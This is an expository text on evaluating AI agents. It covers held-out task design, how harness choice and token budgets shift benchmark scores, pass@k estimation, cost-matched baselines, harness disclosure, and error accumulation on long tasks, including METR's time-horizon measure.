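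STeP's developers aimed to build procedures for tasks known in advance, so this design was sensible. The score is misleading only if readers take it to measure how well the agent would browse other websites. Kapoor and colleagues therefore argue that the held-out tasks should match how general the agent is claimed to be. They distinguish four levels of generality, and in 2024 they checked how many of 17 agent benchmarks had an appropriate held-out set or planned to add one.

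| What the benchmark claims to measure | Example | What to hold out | Benchmarks that did so |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed kind of problem | US school mathematics | new problems of the same kind | 1 of 1 |
| One task under changing conditions | booking flights | changed conditions, such as a redesigned website | 3 of 6 |
| Any task in one domain | using the web | whole tasks | 1 of 8 |
| Tasks in any domain | using the web and controlling robots | whole domains | 0 of 2 |

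Prompts can create coupling too. A few-shot harness puts worked examples into the prompt to show the model what to do, and the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL) ran one on τ-bench's airline tasks. If a harness takes its examples from the tasks used to score the agent, the prompt contains some of the answers. Changing the model's training data would not fix that, so the evaluator has to compare the examples with the test tasks before the run.

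A benchmark-specific harness may also look better than it is because the general one has a technical fault. HAL ran the same models on the airline tasks in a benchmark-specific harness and in a general-purpose one, which did much worse. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) found that only about half of the general harness's runs had ended in a way that triggered grading, and HAL had recorded the rest as failures.

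### Four sources of unfamiliar tasks

Evaluators have four main ways to get tasks that a system wasn't fitted to, and they can combine them.

| Remedy | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Private tasks | experts must write and check them | outsiders can't inspect them |
| Tasks newer than the model | someone must keep finding them and establish when training ended | a new task can closely resemble old ones |
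| A regularly renewed set | each batch needs environments, checks and new runs | batches are small and vary in difficulty |
| An unfamiliar domain | it needs its own tools and graders | the system may fail for lack of a skill its users don't need |

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding benchmark from the freelance company Toptal. Engineers wrote 100 original tasks, of which 76 remain private. Thirty-nine engineers contributed, but only 17 had tasks in the final set. Checking tasks also takes a lot of work. When Dan and colleagues repaired SWE-bench Pro, 23 engineers spent 404 hours reviewing 200 flagged tasks, or about two hours per task. A private set also becomes less useful over time, because developers learn something about it every time they submit a new version and see the score.

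To keep tasks newer than its models, *Harness or Model?* (2026) limits one part of its private test to problems from more than 30 days after 31 January 2026, the latest date on which training ended for any of the models. This method requires knowing when training ended, and asking the model is unreliable. For example, a DeepSeek model gave three different dates, up to a year apart.

SWE-rebench (2026) collects recent GitHub issues, runs every model in the same plain harness, and marks results that include tasks older than the model's release. On its February 2026 batch of 57 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 led with 65.3%, ahead of GPT-5.2 at 64.4%, and the top 20 entries all scored at least 58.0%.

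The leaderboard gives Opus 4.6 a standard error of 0.66 points, which must reflect variation between runs and not the choice of tasks. For 57 tasks, the formula from the first section gives a standard error of about 6 points. The models all attempted the same tasks, so comparisons between them are more precise, but the order of the top 20 still means little. According to AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard*, the next update covered March to May and had 110 tasks. The larger batch reduces the standard error to between 4 and 5 points, but its oldest tasks have been public for longer when models are tested.

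Scores from different batches are even harder to compare. Kimi K2.5 scored 37.9% in January and 58.5% in February, but the tasks had changed, and the maintainers had also removed worked examples from the prompt, dropped an 80-step limit, and, for some tasks, supplied the names of functions that the tests call. The two scores don't show how much each change contributed. Between the same batches, Kimi K2 Thinking went from 6 points ahead of K2.5 to 1 point behind it. To compare scores over time, the maintainers would have to run some unchanged older models on every batch under the same rules.

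Familiarity with the tuning tasks helps a system least when it is tested in a new domain. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) uses a broad version of this test, tuning one harness on five benchmarks from different fields and testing it on five others. This suits a general-purpose agent, but most single-purpose products don't need such a broad test.

### From 60% to 75% on familiar tasks

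Suppose a company improves its coding agent, and the score on its usual set of tasks rises from 60% to 75%. On a fresh set, the old version scores 58% and the new one 62%. The gain is 15 points on the usual set but only 4 on the fresh one. The 11-point difference may come from coupling, but it could have other causes.

Chance is the first explanation to check when a gain is smaller on fresh tasks. Suppose the familiar and fresh sets have 200 tasks each. On the familiar set, the new version solves 40 tasks that the old one failed and fails 10 that the old one solved, a gain of 15 points. On the fresh set, these numbers are 26 and 18, a gain of 4 points. Each gain has a standard error of a little over 3 points. The fresh gain could be luck, since its 95% interval runs from about −2 to 10. The 11-point difference between the gains has a standard error of about 5, so it is probably real, but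 it could be as small as 2 points or as large as 20.

The company also needs to check that an improved agent would gain about as much on the fresh tasks as on the original ones. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* points out that moving to a newer benchmark changes the tasks as well as the chance of memorization, so a difference in scores can't be attributed to memorization alone. The old version's similar scores on the two sets, 60% and 58%, are reassuring, but sets with similar average scores can contain different mixes of easy and hard tasks. If most of the fresh tasks are either trivial or nearly impossible, even a much better agent will gain little on them.

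One check is to run two outside systems on both sets, choosing systems that nobody tuned on the familiar set and of which one is clearly stronger. If the stronger one leads by 15 points on familiar tasks and 14 on fresh ones, the fresh set can detect an improvement of that size, and coupling becomes the better explanation. If it leads by 15 points on familiar tasks but only 5 on fresh ones, the fresh set is less sensitive. The company should also compare the two sets by programming language, project and size of change, and use the same time and token limits for both.

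A faulty grader can also shrink a true gain, but the fresh set's grader would have to shrink it by almost three quarters to turn 15 points into 4. Checking a few dozen patches by hand should reveal a grader that bad.

Two recent coding benchmarks show how hard it is to separate these explanations. Vrdoljak and colleagues report that Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 all scored near 72% on DeepSWE, another set of original tasks, with less than a point between them. On ExpertCrowd-SWE, Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and Astra 63.7%, but Gemini scored 40.0% and DeepSeek less than 35%. Practice on similar tasks may have raised the two Flash models' DeepSWE scores more than the other two models' scores. But for ExpertCrowd-SWE, Toptal deliberately chose tasks that current models found difficult, used a different harness and gave partial credit, so differences between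 the benchmarks could also explain the drop.

If the company's sets pass these checks, it should report a gain of about 4 points on new tasks, with the uncertainty, and separately report the 15-point gain on tasks it had used for development. It can then run the new model in the old harness on both sets to see whether the extra gain came from the model or the harness. Once its developers start fixing failures on the fresh set, those tasks are no longer new, and the company will need another set to test its next claim.

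### Practice can be real learning

A gain that is larger on familiar tasks than on unfamiliar ones can still be useful. A model trained on thousands of Python repairs may have become better at repairing Python, and much of that improvement is worth having for a company that maintains Python software.

There is evidence that some gains from tuning carry over to tasks outside the tuning set. In *TransHarness*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) tuned harnesses using 300 records of runs from outside the test benchmarks and reported improvements on several of those benchmarks. The harness that Zhang and colleagues evolved with GPT-5.4 also raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score on the held-out tasks from 70.2% to 73.6%, which a set of remembered fixes for the tuning tasks wouldn't have done.

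A test in an unfamiliar setting can also make a model that has learned something look worse. In *CoTrace* (2026), a model solved 34.7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of GitHub issues, before it was trained on examples of command-line work, and 24.7% afterward. The trained model ended 155 tasks without submitting a patch. In a harness adapted to the model, that happened on 64 tasks, and it solved 35.0%.

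How different the held-out tasks should be therefore depends on what the agent is for. The medical equipment maker is right to tune its quoting agent to its own price lists and discount rules, and it has no use for a test on legal research. It should test the agent on quote requests that arrive after the tuning is finished. If it later wants the same agent to handle supplier contracts, the company will also need to test it on contracts that were not used for tuning.

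## Fixing the harness and the budget

A gain that holds on new tasks is real, but it may not come from the model. Developers often release a new model together with a new harness and a larger token budget, and any of the three can raise the score. To find out which one did, an evaluator has to hold two of them fixed while changing the third.

### How a harness changes the score

Long runs eventually produce more text than a model can read at once. Some harnesses then delete the oldest text, while others summarise it, or store it and bring back relevant parts later. Zhu, Sun and colleagues point out that a model may solve a long task when the harness brings back old text but fail it when the harness deletes that text, because a key early observation is gone. They also compare two harnesses with very different standing instructions. One has about 200 words that only specify the output format,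 and the other has about 2,000 words, including worked examples and a planning procedure.

Tool definitions can also cause failures that look like the model's fault. For example, a definition that Google's interface accepts may cause an error in OpenAI's. Giving an agent fewer tools can also help. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by the web company Vercel that cutting its agent's tools from 15 to 2 raised the success rate from 80% to 100%.

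Small differences in how the harness turns the model's output into actions can change the score a lot. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested GLM 5.1 on 350 GitHub issues in OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness. In one setup, the model had to write its patch as text in its final reply. It solved only 19.3% of the tasks, mainly because a wrong line number or a missing line break stopped patches from applying. In the other setup, the model solved 71.2% by editing the files directly, and separate software extracted the patch. The second setup also prepared the workspace better and gave fuller instructions, so the output format may not explain the whole gap.

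Retries and self-checks affect what happens after a mistake. A harness can stop at the first failed tool call, or try again and show the model a clear error message. It can also check each step for problems, such as a test command that ran no tests. These checks use extra tokens, but they can catch a faulty patch before the agent submits it.

Stopping rules can end a run too early without any sign of a technical fault. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Kimi K2.7 on ClawMark, a benchmark of office work that spans several simulated days. Kimi averaged 70.4 out of 100 in the harness OpenCode and 12.0 in Codex CLI, although every Codex CLI run ended normally and left work that the grader could read. In a third harness, Pi CLI, Kimi averaged 11.9. In 40.5% of the Pi CLI runs, the model's reasoning included a planned action, but its response contained no tool call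 or visible text. That fault can't explain most of the gap with OpenCode, because affected runs scored only about a point lower than the others.

### One harness for all models, or a grid

Evaluators can compare models by running them all in the same harness, as Deng and colleagues did for SWE-bench Pro. The results show which model does best in that harness, but not whether the ranking would be the same in another one.

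*The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models on banking conduct rules in five harnesses, and the models' ranking changed with the harness. The average score across models was similar in every harness, from 87.3% to 92.1% of cases handled correctly. But one Qwen model ranked first in a harness with a built-in reviewer and last in one where it had to search for the bank's policy. The exact ranks are unreliable because the confidence intervals of adjacent models overlap.

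The alternative is a grid, in which every model runs in every harness. A grid shows how much the score depends on the model and how much on the harness, and whether some models suit some harnesses better than others. Its drawback is the number of runs, since four models in four harnesses need sixteen sets.

A two-by-two grid of models and harnesses can be enough to answer a practical question. Suppose the medical equipment maker replaces both the model and the harness of its quoting agent, and the pass rate on 200 quote requests rises from 55% to 75%. The company then tests the two missing combinations, the old model with the new harness and the new model with the old harness.

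| | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 55% | 68% |
| New model | 60% | 75% |

The new harness adds 13 points with the old model and 15 with the new one. The new model adds 5 points in the old harness and 7 in the new one. If any two of these systems disagree on about 40 requests, each of these gains has a standard error of about 3 points. The harness clearly helped, and the model probably did too. The new model gains 2 points more from the new harness than the old model does, but this difference, called an interaction, is too small to distinguish from chance.

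### A three-by-three grid

Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that the harness often affects the score on long tasks more than the choice of model does, when the models have similar ability. To test this, they ran three models in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with two runs per combination and a limit of 50 steps.

The minimal harness keeps the whole history, uses long tool descriptions and doesn't retry failed tool calls. The improved harness summarises old steps, retrieves relevant ones, shortens the tool descriptions and retries failed calls. The full harness adds a self-check at every step, detects repeated actions and can return to an earlier state.

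The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over the two runs. The last column and bottom row give variances (the average squared distance from the mean) in squared percentage points.

| | GLM-5.1 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.6 | Variance across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 52.5 | 55.0 | 52.0 | 1.72 |
| Improved | 56.5 | 58.5 | 59.0 | 1.17 |
| Full | 65.5 | 63.5 | 60.5 | 4.22 |
| Variance across harnesses | 29.56 | 12.17 | 13.72 | |

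GLM-5.1's three scores average 58.2 and lie 5.7 below, 1.7 below and 7.3 above that average. Their variance, the mean of the squared distances, is 29.56. The variances in the bottom row average 18.48, and those in the last column average 2.37. The paper's main result is the ratio of the first average to the second, 7.8.

Both averages include the interaction between harness and model, which a standard variance decomposition separates out. The nine scores in this grid have a total variance of 19.0, of which the harness accounts for 16.7 (88%), the model for 0.6 and the interaction for 1.8.

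The ratio depends heavily on which models and harnesses the researchers chose. They picked these three models because they were nearly tied on a coding leaderboard, at 45.4, 45.3 and 44.6, so the variance across models was likely to be small. If they had replaced Kimi with a model that scored 15 points lower in every harness, the variance across harnesses would have stayed at 18.48, but the variance across models would have risen to about 62, and the ratio would have fallen from 7.8 to 0.3.

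The minimal harness also widens the spread, because the researchers designed it as a bare baseline. Without that harness, the ratio is about 3.3. The 50-step limit may contribute too. The researchers found that runs in the minimal harness often reached a plausible fix and then used up their remaining steps, so a larger budget might have narrowed the gap between harnesses.

The number of runs is also small. Within a harness, the best and worst models are only 2.5 to 5 points apart, and with 100 tasks such gaps could easily be due to chance. The paper also reports that two models swapped places in six of nine comparisons between harnesses. If the models were equally good and only chance ordered them, we would expect four or five swaps, so six is not evidence that the harness changes which model is better.

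In all nine combinations, the two runs differ by at most 1 point, which is surprisingly little. The run-to-run spread that Bjarnason and colleagues measured on 500 tasks implies typical differences of roughly 2 to 5 points on 100 tasks. The repeat runs may therefore make the results look more stable than they are.

The average gain of 10 points from the minimal to the full harness is still good evidence that harness design matters. Zhang, Xu and colleagues limit their claim to models of similar ability and don't present 7.8 as a universal ratio. For a company that has narrowed its choice to three nearly equal models, the grid suggests that improving a poor harness would help more than switching models.

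### Studies with other models and harnesses

Zheng and colleagues reported that the choice of harness can affect scores about as much as the choice of model. Scores differed by up to 29.4 points among nine models in OpenClaw, and by up to 27.4 points among five harnesses running Qwen 3.6-flash. With the stronger GLM 5.1, the same five harnesses differed by only 12.5 points, so the two effects were similar only for the weaker model.

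A revised version of the study ran three models in seven harnesses, three times each. The largest gap between harnesses was 24.3 points, again with Qwen. But the average variance, calculated as for the three-by-three grid, is about 29 across harnesses and 102 across models, a ratio of about 0.3. These models weren't chosen for being close. One of the seven harnesses had been tuned on the test tasks, so its scores can't be fairly compared with the others.

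*How good is your harness?* analysed scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and found that picking the best harness raises scores about as much as picking the best model. It also found that some harnesses work better with some models than with others.

On a wider range of tasks, the model mattered more than the harness. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 54 benchmarks in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*. They ran each model in Terminus-2, a harness that works with any model, and in its developer's harness. After adjusting for the difficulty of each benchmark, they estimated a gap of 45 points between the best and worst models and 9 points between the best and worst harnesses. The models ranged from GPT-5 nano to Claude Opus 4.6, which makes a large gap between models likely, and none of the harnesses was deliberately minimal. The average scores for ShellBench's harnesses were even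 closer together.

The effect of the harness relative to that of the model can depend on which models a study includes. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a medical benchmark, attributes 58% of the variance in its scores to the model, 12% to the harness, 12% to their interaction and 18% to differences between runs. On its memory tasks, the ratio of harness variance to model variance was 0.64 with all five models and 1.45 with only the three main ones.

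These results don't contradict each other, because each ratio describes only the models and harnesses in one grid. There is no general answer to whether the model or the harness matters more. A more useful question is how many points a particular change of model or harness adds.

Interactions between model and harness can be much larger than the three-by-three grid suggests. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues ran four models in four harnesses, four times per task. On 45 SWE-bench tasks in OpenCode, MiniMax M3 scored 62.8% and DeepSeek V4 Flash 32.2%. In Codex CLI, their ranking reversed, as MiniMax fell to 30.6% and DeepSeek rose slightly to 36.1%. On LOCA-Bench, which tests planning over long contexts, MiniMax scored 87.0% in Codex CLI and 12.7% in Pi CLI. A model's score in one harness can therefore be a poor guide to its score in another.

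### Swings in published scores

Harness effects of this size also appear in scores used to compare leading models. According to Zhang, Xu and colleagues, Epoch AI found that changing only the harness moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. They also note that the top six models on SWE-bench Pro were within 4.9 points of each other in a shared harness, while Claude Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points when run in Claude Code instead. A table that mixes results from the two harnesses could therefore reverse the order of several models.

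The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) was an early attempt to separate these effects on a large scale. It ran nine models on nine benchmarks, about 21,700 runs in all. For several benchmarks it used both a harness written for that benchmark and a general-purpose one. On a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent, a harness for coding, and 34% in the general one. GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. (HAL has misrecorded some of the general harness's runs on other tasks, so part of these gaps may be technical.)

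Each model lost 34 points, so Sonnet led by 22 points in both harnesses. A large harness effect therefore doesn't always change the ranking, but it does mean that a score from one harness can't be compared with a score from the other.

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are a more recent example. On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation gave the model 62.7% in its standard harness and 99.9% in a harness that uses context-management features designed by OpenAI. The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models. A developer who can use the same features may care more about the higher score, which shows what Astra can do with software built to suit it. It would be wrong to treat the gap between 99.9% and another model's score in the standard harness as a difference between the models.

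### Users buy the whole agent

One objection to shared harnesses is that customers of Claude Code or Codex never use them. The vendor may also have trained its model to work with its own harness, so testing the model without it could penalise good engineering.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues agree that companies use agents this way, but reply that comparing products is a different task from comparing models. Many companies also build their own harness and buy only access to a model. They need to know which model works best in their harness, and they can't reliably learn that from a vendor's own figure or from a public ranking that uses a different, shared harness.

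The objection shows that no shared harness is neutral. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models can improve harnesses, compared a shared harness with each model's native one in 20 cases. The shared harness did better in 11 and the native one in 9, so native harnesses had no general advantage. On one set of tasks, however, both GPT models did much better in Codex, their native harness, while two Claude models and Kimi did about equally well in the shared harness and their own. A test that used only the shared harness would have underrated the GPT models there. Running each model in both kinds of harness, as Shi and colleagues did, reveals such cases but doubles the cost.

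### Scores at different budgets

Even with a fixed harness, a comparison can be unfair if the token budget is too small, because an agent that runs out of tokens gets the same zero as one that could never solve the task.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, measured the benefit of larger budgets. It tested three generations of Claude Opus (4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three of GPT (5, 5.2 and 5.4) in one simple harness. The tasks came from five benchmarks: Terminal-Bench 2.0, SWE-bench Pro, FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields) and HealthBench (medical conversations).

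Each run had a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark. When the context grew too long, the model summarised its earlier work and continued. It could submit up to 999 answers. In half of the runs, the model received feedback on whether each answer was right, and in the other half it received only confirmation that the answer had been saved. Each model ran five times per task under each condition.

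For the benchmarks with pass-or-fail grading, the score at a budget of *t* tokens is

score(*t*) = runs with a correct submission within *t* tokens / all runs

One set of long runs therefore gives a curve of scores. The next table shows the average gain from extending the usual published budget to the study's limit.

| Benchmark | Usual budget in tokens | Extended budget | Average gain in points |
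|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains in the top two rows varied widely between models. The comparison starts from the highest published limits, so the small gains on the coding benchmarks don't show that budget is unimportant there. Some evaluators give Terminal-Bench agents less than a million tokens, and all six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench when they reached 10 million tokens.

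The researchers added earlier data from two kinds of cybersecurity test. On 71 short hacking challenges, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. On a simulated 32-step attack, three of five models were still improving at 100 million. When a test is meant to reveal dangerous abilities, testing with a small token budget may therefore make a model look safer than it is.

Newer models usually made better use of large budgets. On FrontierMath, Opus 4 and GPT-5 levelled off early, while later models generally kept improving. On all six benchmarks in this part of the analysis, newer models solved tasks that older ones hadn't. They also solved tasks more consistently on five of the benchmarks, but used fewer tokens per solved task on only four.

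A small fixed budget can therefore hide progress. Suppose an old model scores 20% with 1 million tokens and 22% with 10 million, while a new one scores 30% and 50%. The new model leads by 10 percentage points at the small budget and 28 at the large one, so an evaluator who publishes only the small-budget result will understate the gap between the models. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing model generations at equal budgets over a wide range.

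A weakness of the curves is that they give credit if any submission in a run was correct, even when the model had no way to know which one. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks, though not on SWE-bench Pro. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the model learned whether it was right and 9.3 when it didn't, but few people with an expert question have an answer key to provide that feedback. The study also used only one harness and 12 FrontierMath problems, so the size of that gain is uncertain.

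### Several attempts at the same task

Evaluators can also spend a larger budget on separate attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

An agent that succeeds 30% of the time fails five times in a row with probability 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so its pass@5 is about 83%. A chart that compares this 83% with another agent's single-attempt score of 50% would make the weaker agent look much stronger.

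The calculation assumes a 30% chance of success on every task. Suppose the agent succeeds 60% of the time on half the tasks and never on the other half. Its average is still 30%, but its pass@5 is only about 49%, because extra attempts don't help with tasks it can't do. Real results show the same effect. MiniMax in OpenCode averaged 62.8% on the 45 SWE-bench tasks, and the formula predicts that four attempts would solve 98% of them, but four attempts actually solved 82.2%.

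Evaluators should therefore estimate pass@k separately for each task and then average. If an agent makes *n* attempts at a task and *c* of them succeed, the standard estimate is

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of *n*. With 10 attempts and 3 successes, there are 252 possible groups of five attempts, of which 21 contain no success. The estimate of pass@5 for that task is therefore 231/252, or 92%. This is higher than the 83% from putting 3/10 into the simple formula, which gives answers that are too low on average when *p* itself comes from a few attempts.

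Pass@k also assumes that someone can tell which attempt succeeded. That is realistic if the user has a reliable automatic check, such as a program that verifies mathematical proofs, but for most work a person or a model has to choose an attempt. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) had one model choose among five attempts by Claude Opus 4.6 at each Terminal-Bench task, which raised the score from 74.7% to 79.4%. In the harness-evolution experiments by Wang and colleagues, letting the model choose among five attempts raised the score less than a third as much as counting a task as solved if any of the five succeeded.

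McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs that each had a tenth of the tokens, counting the ten as a success if any succeeded. Using ten short runs raised the average score from 41.7% to 60.6% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 65.7% to 72.0% on Terminal-Bench. Scores on FrontierMath and SWE-bench Pro rose by just under 3 points. On the last three benchmarks, the short runs did better only when the total budget was near its limit, because each run needed enough tokens to make progress. On FrontierMath, three of the newest models did worse with ten short runs than with one long one.

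### Baselines at the same cost

If repeated attempts can raise a score, a complicated harness should have to do better than simple retries at the same cost. Kapoor and colleagues made this comparison in *AI Agents That Matter*, using HumanEval, a set of short programming problems that come with example tests. In their simplest baseline, the model tried again, up to five times, whenever its program failed the example tests. A second baseline also made the model's output slightly more random with each retry. A third started with a cheap model and moved to a more expensive one after each failure.

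The baseline with rising randomness was about as accurate as the best of three elaborate published agents. Two of those agents cost over 50% more to run, and the third cost over 50 times more. Their designs may help on other problems, but on HumanEval the added complexity had no clear benefit over trying again. A paper that compared these agents only with a single attempt would have credited their design with a gain that repeated attempts could also produce.

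A cost comparison can also rule out some harnesses for a given model. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on the 350 tasks of Claw-SWE-Bench, Hermes Agent solved 81.7% for $36, ZeroClaw 76.1% for $99 and GenericAgent 71.5% for $12. ZeroClaw solved fewer tasks than Hermes Agent and cost more, so these figures give no reason to choose it. The choice between Hermes Agent and GenericAgent depends on how much an extra solved task is worth.

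An equal budget can mean equal tokens or equal spending, and the two can favour different models. Shi and colleagues found that the strongest models used fewer tokens than weaker ones at every level of difficulty, but weaker models still cost only a third to a half as much per attempt. Buyers should compare models at equal spending, but researchers studying what models can do are better off plotting scores against tokens, because prices can change without any change in ability.

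Token counts should include failed runs. In the study by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, the 5% of one Qwen agent's coding runs that used the most tokens accounted for about 83% of its total use, and nearly all its tokens went to failed runs. Low use isn't always a good sign, because an agent that gives up early also uses few tokens.

### What to disclose beside a score

Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose a "harness card" with seven headings. The table shows how they fill it in for their full harness, with some headings reworded.

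| Heading | Details for the full harness |
|---|---|
| Execution | Docker containers, 50 steps, 120 seconds per step |
| Tools | only those relevant to the task, with short descriptions and structured error messages |
| Context | at most 32,000 tokens, with old steps summarised and the five most relevant retrieved |
| Retries and recovery | three tries after an error, and a return to one of the last three saved states |
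| Records | full logs and ten saved states |
| Checks | self-check at each step, validation of the output, detection of repeated actions |
| Permissions | mainly a list of permitted tools |

The card needs to list the exact versions of the model and harness, because either can change without a new name. It should also name the provider that ran the model. Zhu, Sun and colleagues note that one provider's safety filter may block a request that another's allows.

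The budget needs equal detail. Evaluators should state the token limit, the number of attempts, whether the agent received feedback on its answers, how they chose among attempts, and the total cost, including failures. If they can afford it, they should publish scores at several budgets. They should also say how many runs stopped at a limit, since a high number suggests the score would rise with a larger budget.

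A developer that discloses its harness can still try ten harnesses and publish only the one that makes its model look best. A second score from a harness the developer didn't choose is a useful check, and so is the number of configurations the developer tried.

A useful report on the quoting agent could be short: "The new model in the new harness passed 75% of 200 requests, with one attempt each, no feedback from the grader and a limit of 2 million tokens. The old model in the same harness, with the same limits, passed 68%. Three runs reached the token limit, and the average cost was $0.40 per request, including failures."

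## Measuring long tasks and repeated success

The quoting agent's 75% is a pass rate for single, short jobs. A sales manager might also want to know whether the agent can prepare a long tender with hundreds of items, and whether it gets the same quote right every time. An agent that does well on short tasks can still fail at either.

### How small errors add up

Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right with probability *p*, no step affects the next, and one mistake ruins the task. Its chance of getting through *t* steps is then *p*ᵗ. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange this to find the length *H* that an agent completes with success rate *s*:

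*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.5% | 138 | 45 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Halving an agent's error rate per step doubles the length of task it can complete half the time. On a benchmark of 500 one-step tasks, a rise from 99% to 99.5% is about one standard error, and most readers would rightly ignore it. On long tasks, the same rise increases that length from 69 steps to 138. Agents may therefore still be improving quickly at longer work when their scores on short tasks level off near 100%.

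The formula can underestimate an agent's chance of success, because agents often notice and repair their mistakes. If an agent with 99% accuracy per step repairs half of its errors before they do any damage, it has about a 50% chance of completing 138 steps, instead of 69. The formula can also overestimate the chance of success, because one error may make the next more likely.

### Adding numbers for a hundred turns

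Sinha and colleagues asked whether models fail at long tasks because they can't work out what to do or because they make mistakes while doing it. The researchers built a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that maps common five-letter words to whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, it gets one word, looks up the word's number and adds it to a running total.

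In the first experiment, seven models of different sizes from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families answered without reasoning first. Five of them got the first step right almost every time. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns, so its average accuracy over those turns must have been below about 95.5%. At a steady 99%, it would have taken about 69 turns for half of its runs to contain a mistake. Larger models completed more turns without a mistake than smaller ones, although nearly all of them could do a single step.

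Accuracy also fell as the runs went on, which breaks the formula's assumption of a constant *p*. The growing text might have been harder to use, or the model's own mistakes might have led to more mistakes. To separate these explanations, the researchers rewrote the model's past answers. When every past answer was correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at turn 1, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as they inserted more wrong answers.

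Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest it happens because a language model learns to produce likely continuations of a text, and after a string of wrong answers, another wrong answer is a likely continuation. Models with more than 200 billion parameters performed almost perfectly after 100 turns of correct history, but they also did worse after a history of errors.

Reasoning before each answer removed the effect in the Qwen3 models. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed steady even when every earlier answer was wrong, perhaps because their reasoning never referred back to those answers. For models without reasoning, deleting old turns from the context helped, while an instruction to check each answer only partly fixed the problem. A harness that trims old text may therefore prevent some errors from leading to more, though an agent on a real job often needs its history.

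In another experiment, the models got many words at once, and the researchers looked for the longest list that each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't manage more than six words. With reasoning, GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Newer models have since replaced all of these, but the gap between the top two shows how much a small difference in accuracy per step matters over a long task. By the formula, GPT-5 made about one error in 9,750 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet about one in 1,940. That is 99.99% and 99.95% accuracy per step, so a test of single steps would have shown a tie.

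The task is artificial. A real agent would write a short program to do the sum and could correct a wrong total, but corrections earn no credit in this task. Sinha and colleagues regard success on it as necessary for long work but not sufficient. They also found self-conditioning in more realistic agent benchmarks, so multiplying per-step accuracy across the steps of a long job gives only a rough guess of performance.

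### METR's time horizon

Real jobs have no fixed number of steps, and one agent may fix a bug in 20 commands while another takes 200. METR instead measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. Kwa and colleagues introduced this measure in the study that also rated tasks for messiness, now titled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured this way, at which it should succeed half the time.

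METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals with an average of about five years of experience to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, which gives one very slow person less influence than an ordinary average would. For times of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses expert estimates or times from quality checks.

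METR first chooses the harness using a separate, smaller set of tasks. The agent then attempts each task in the main set six times, within a limit on tokens and time. Afterwards, reviewers look at suspicious runs and rescore them if necessary.

The last step is to fit a curve. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that METR uses a logistic regression, which here predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The curve starts near 100% for very short tasks and falls towards zero for very long ones. It can be written as

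chance of success on a task of length *t* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

where *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* determines how steeply the curve falls. Suppose *h* is 4 hours and *b* is 1. The agent then has an 80% chance on a one-hour task, 50% on a four-hour task and 20% on a 16-hour task, so its 80% horizon is one hour. The step formula would predict something different for an agent with the same 50% horizon, namely an 80% horizon of 77 minutes and only a 6% chance at 16 hours.

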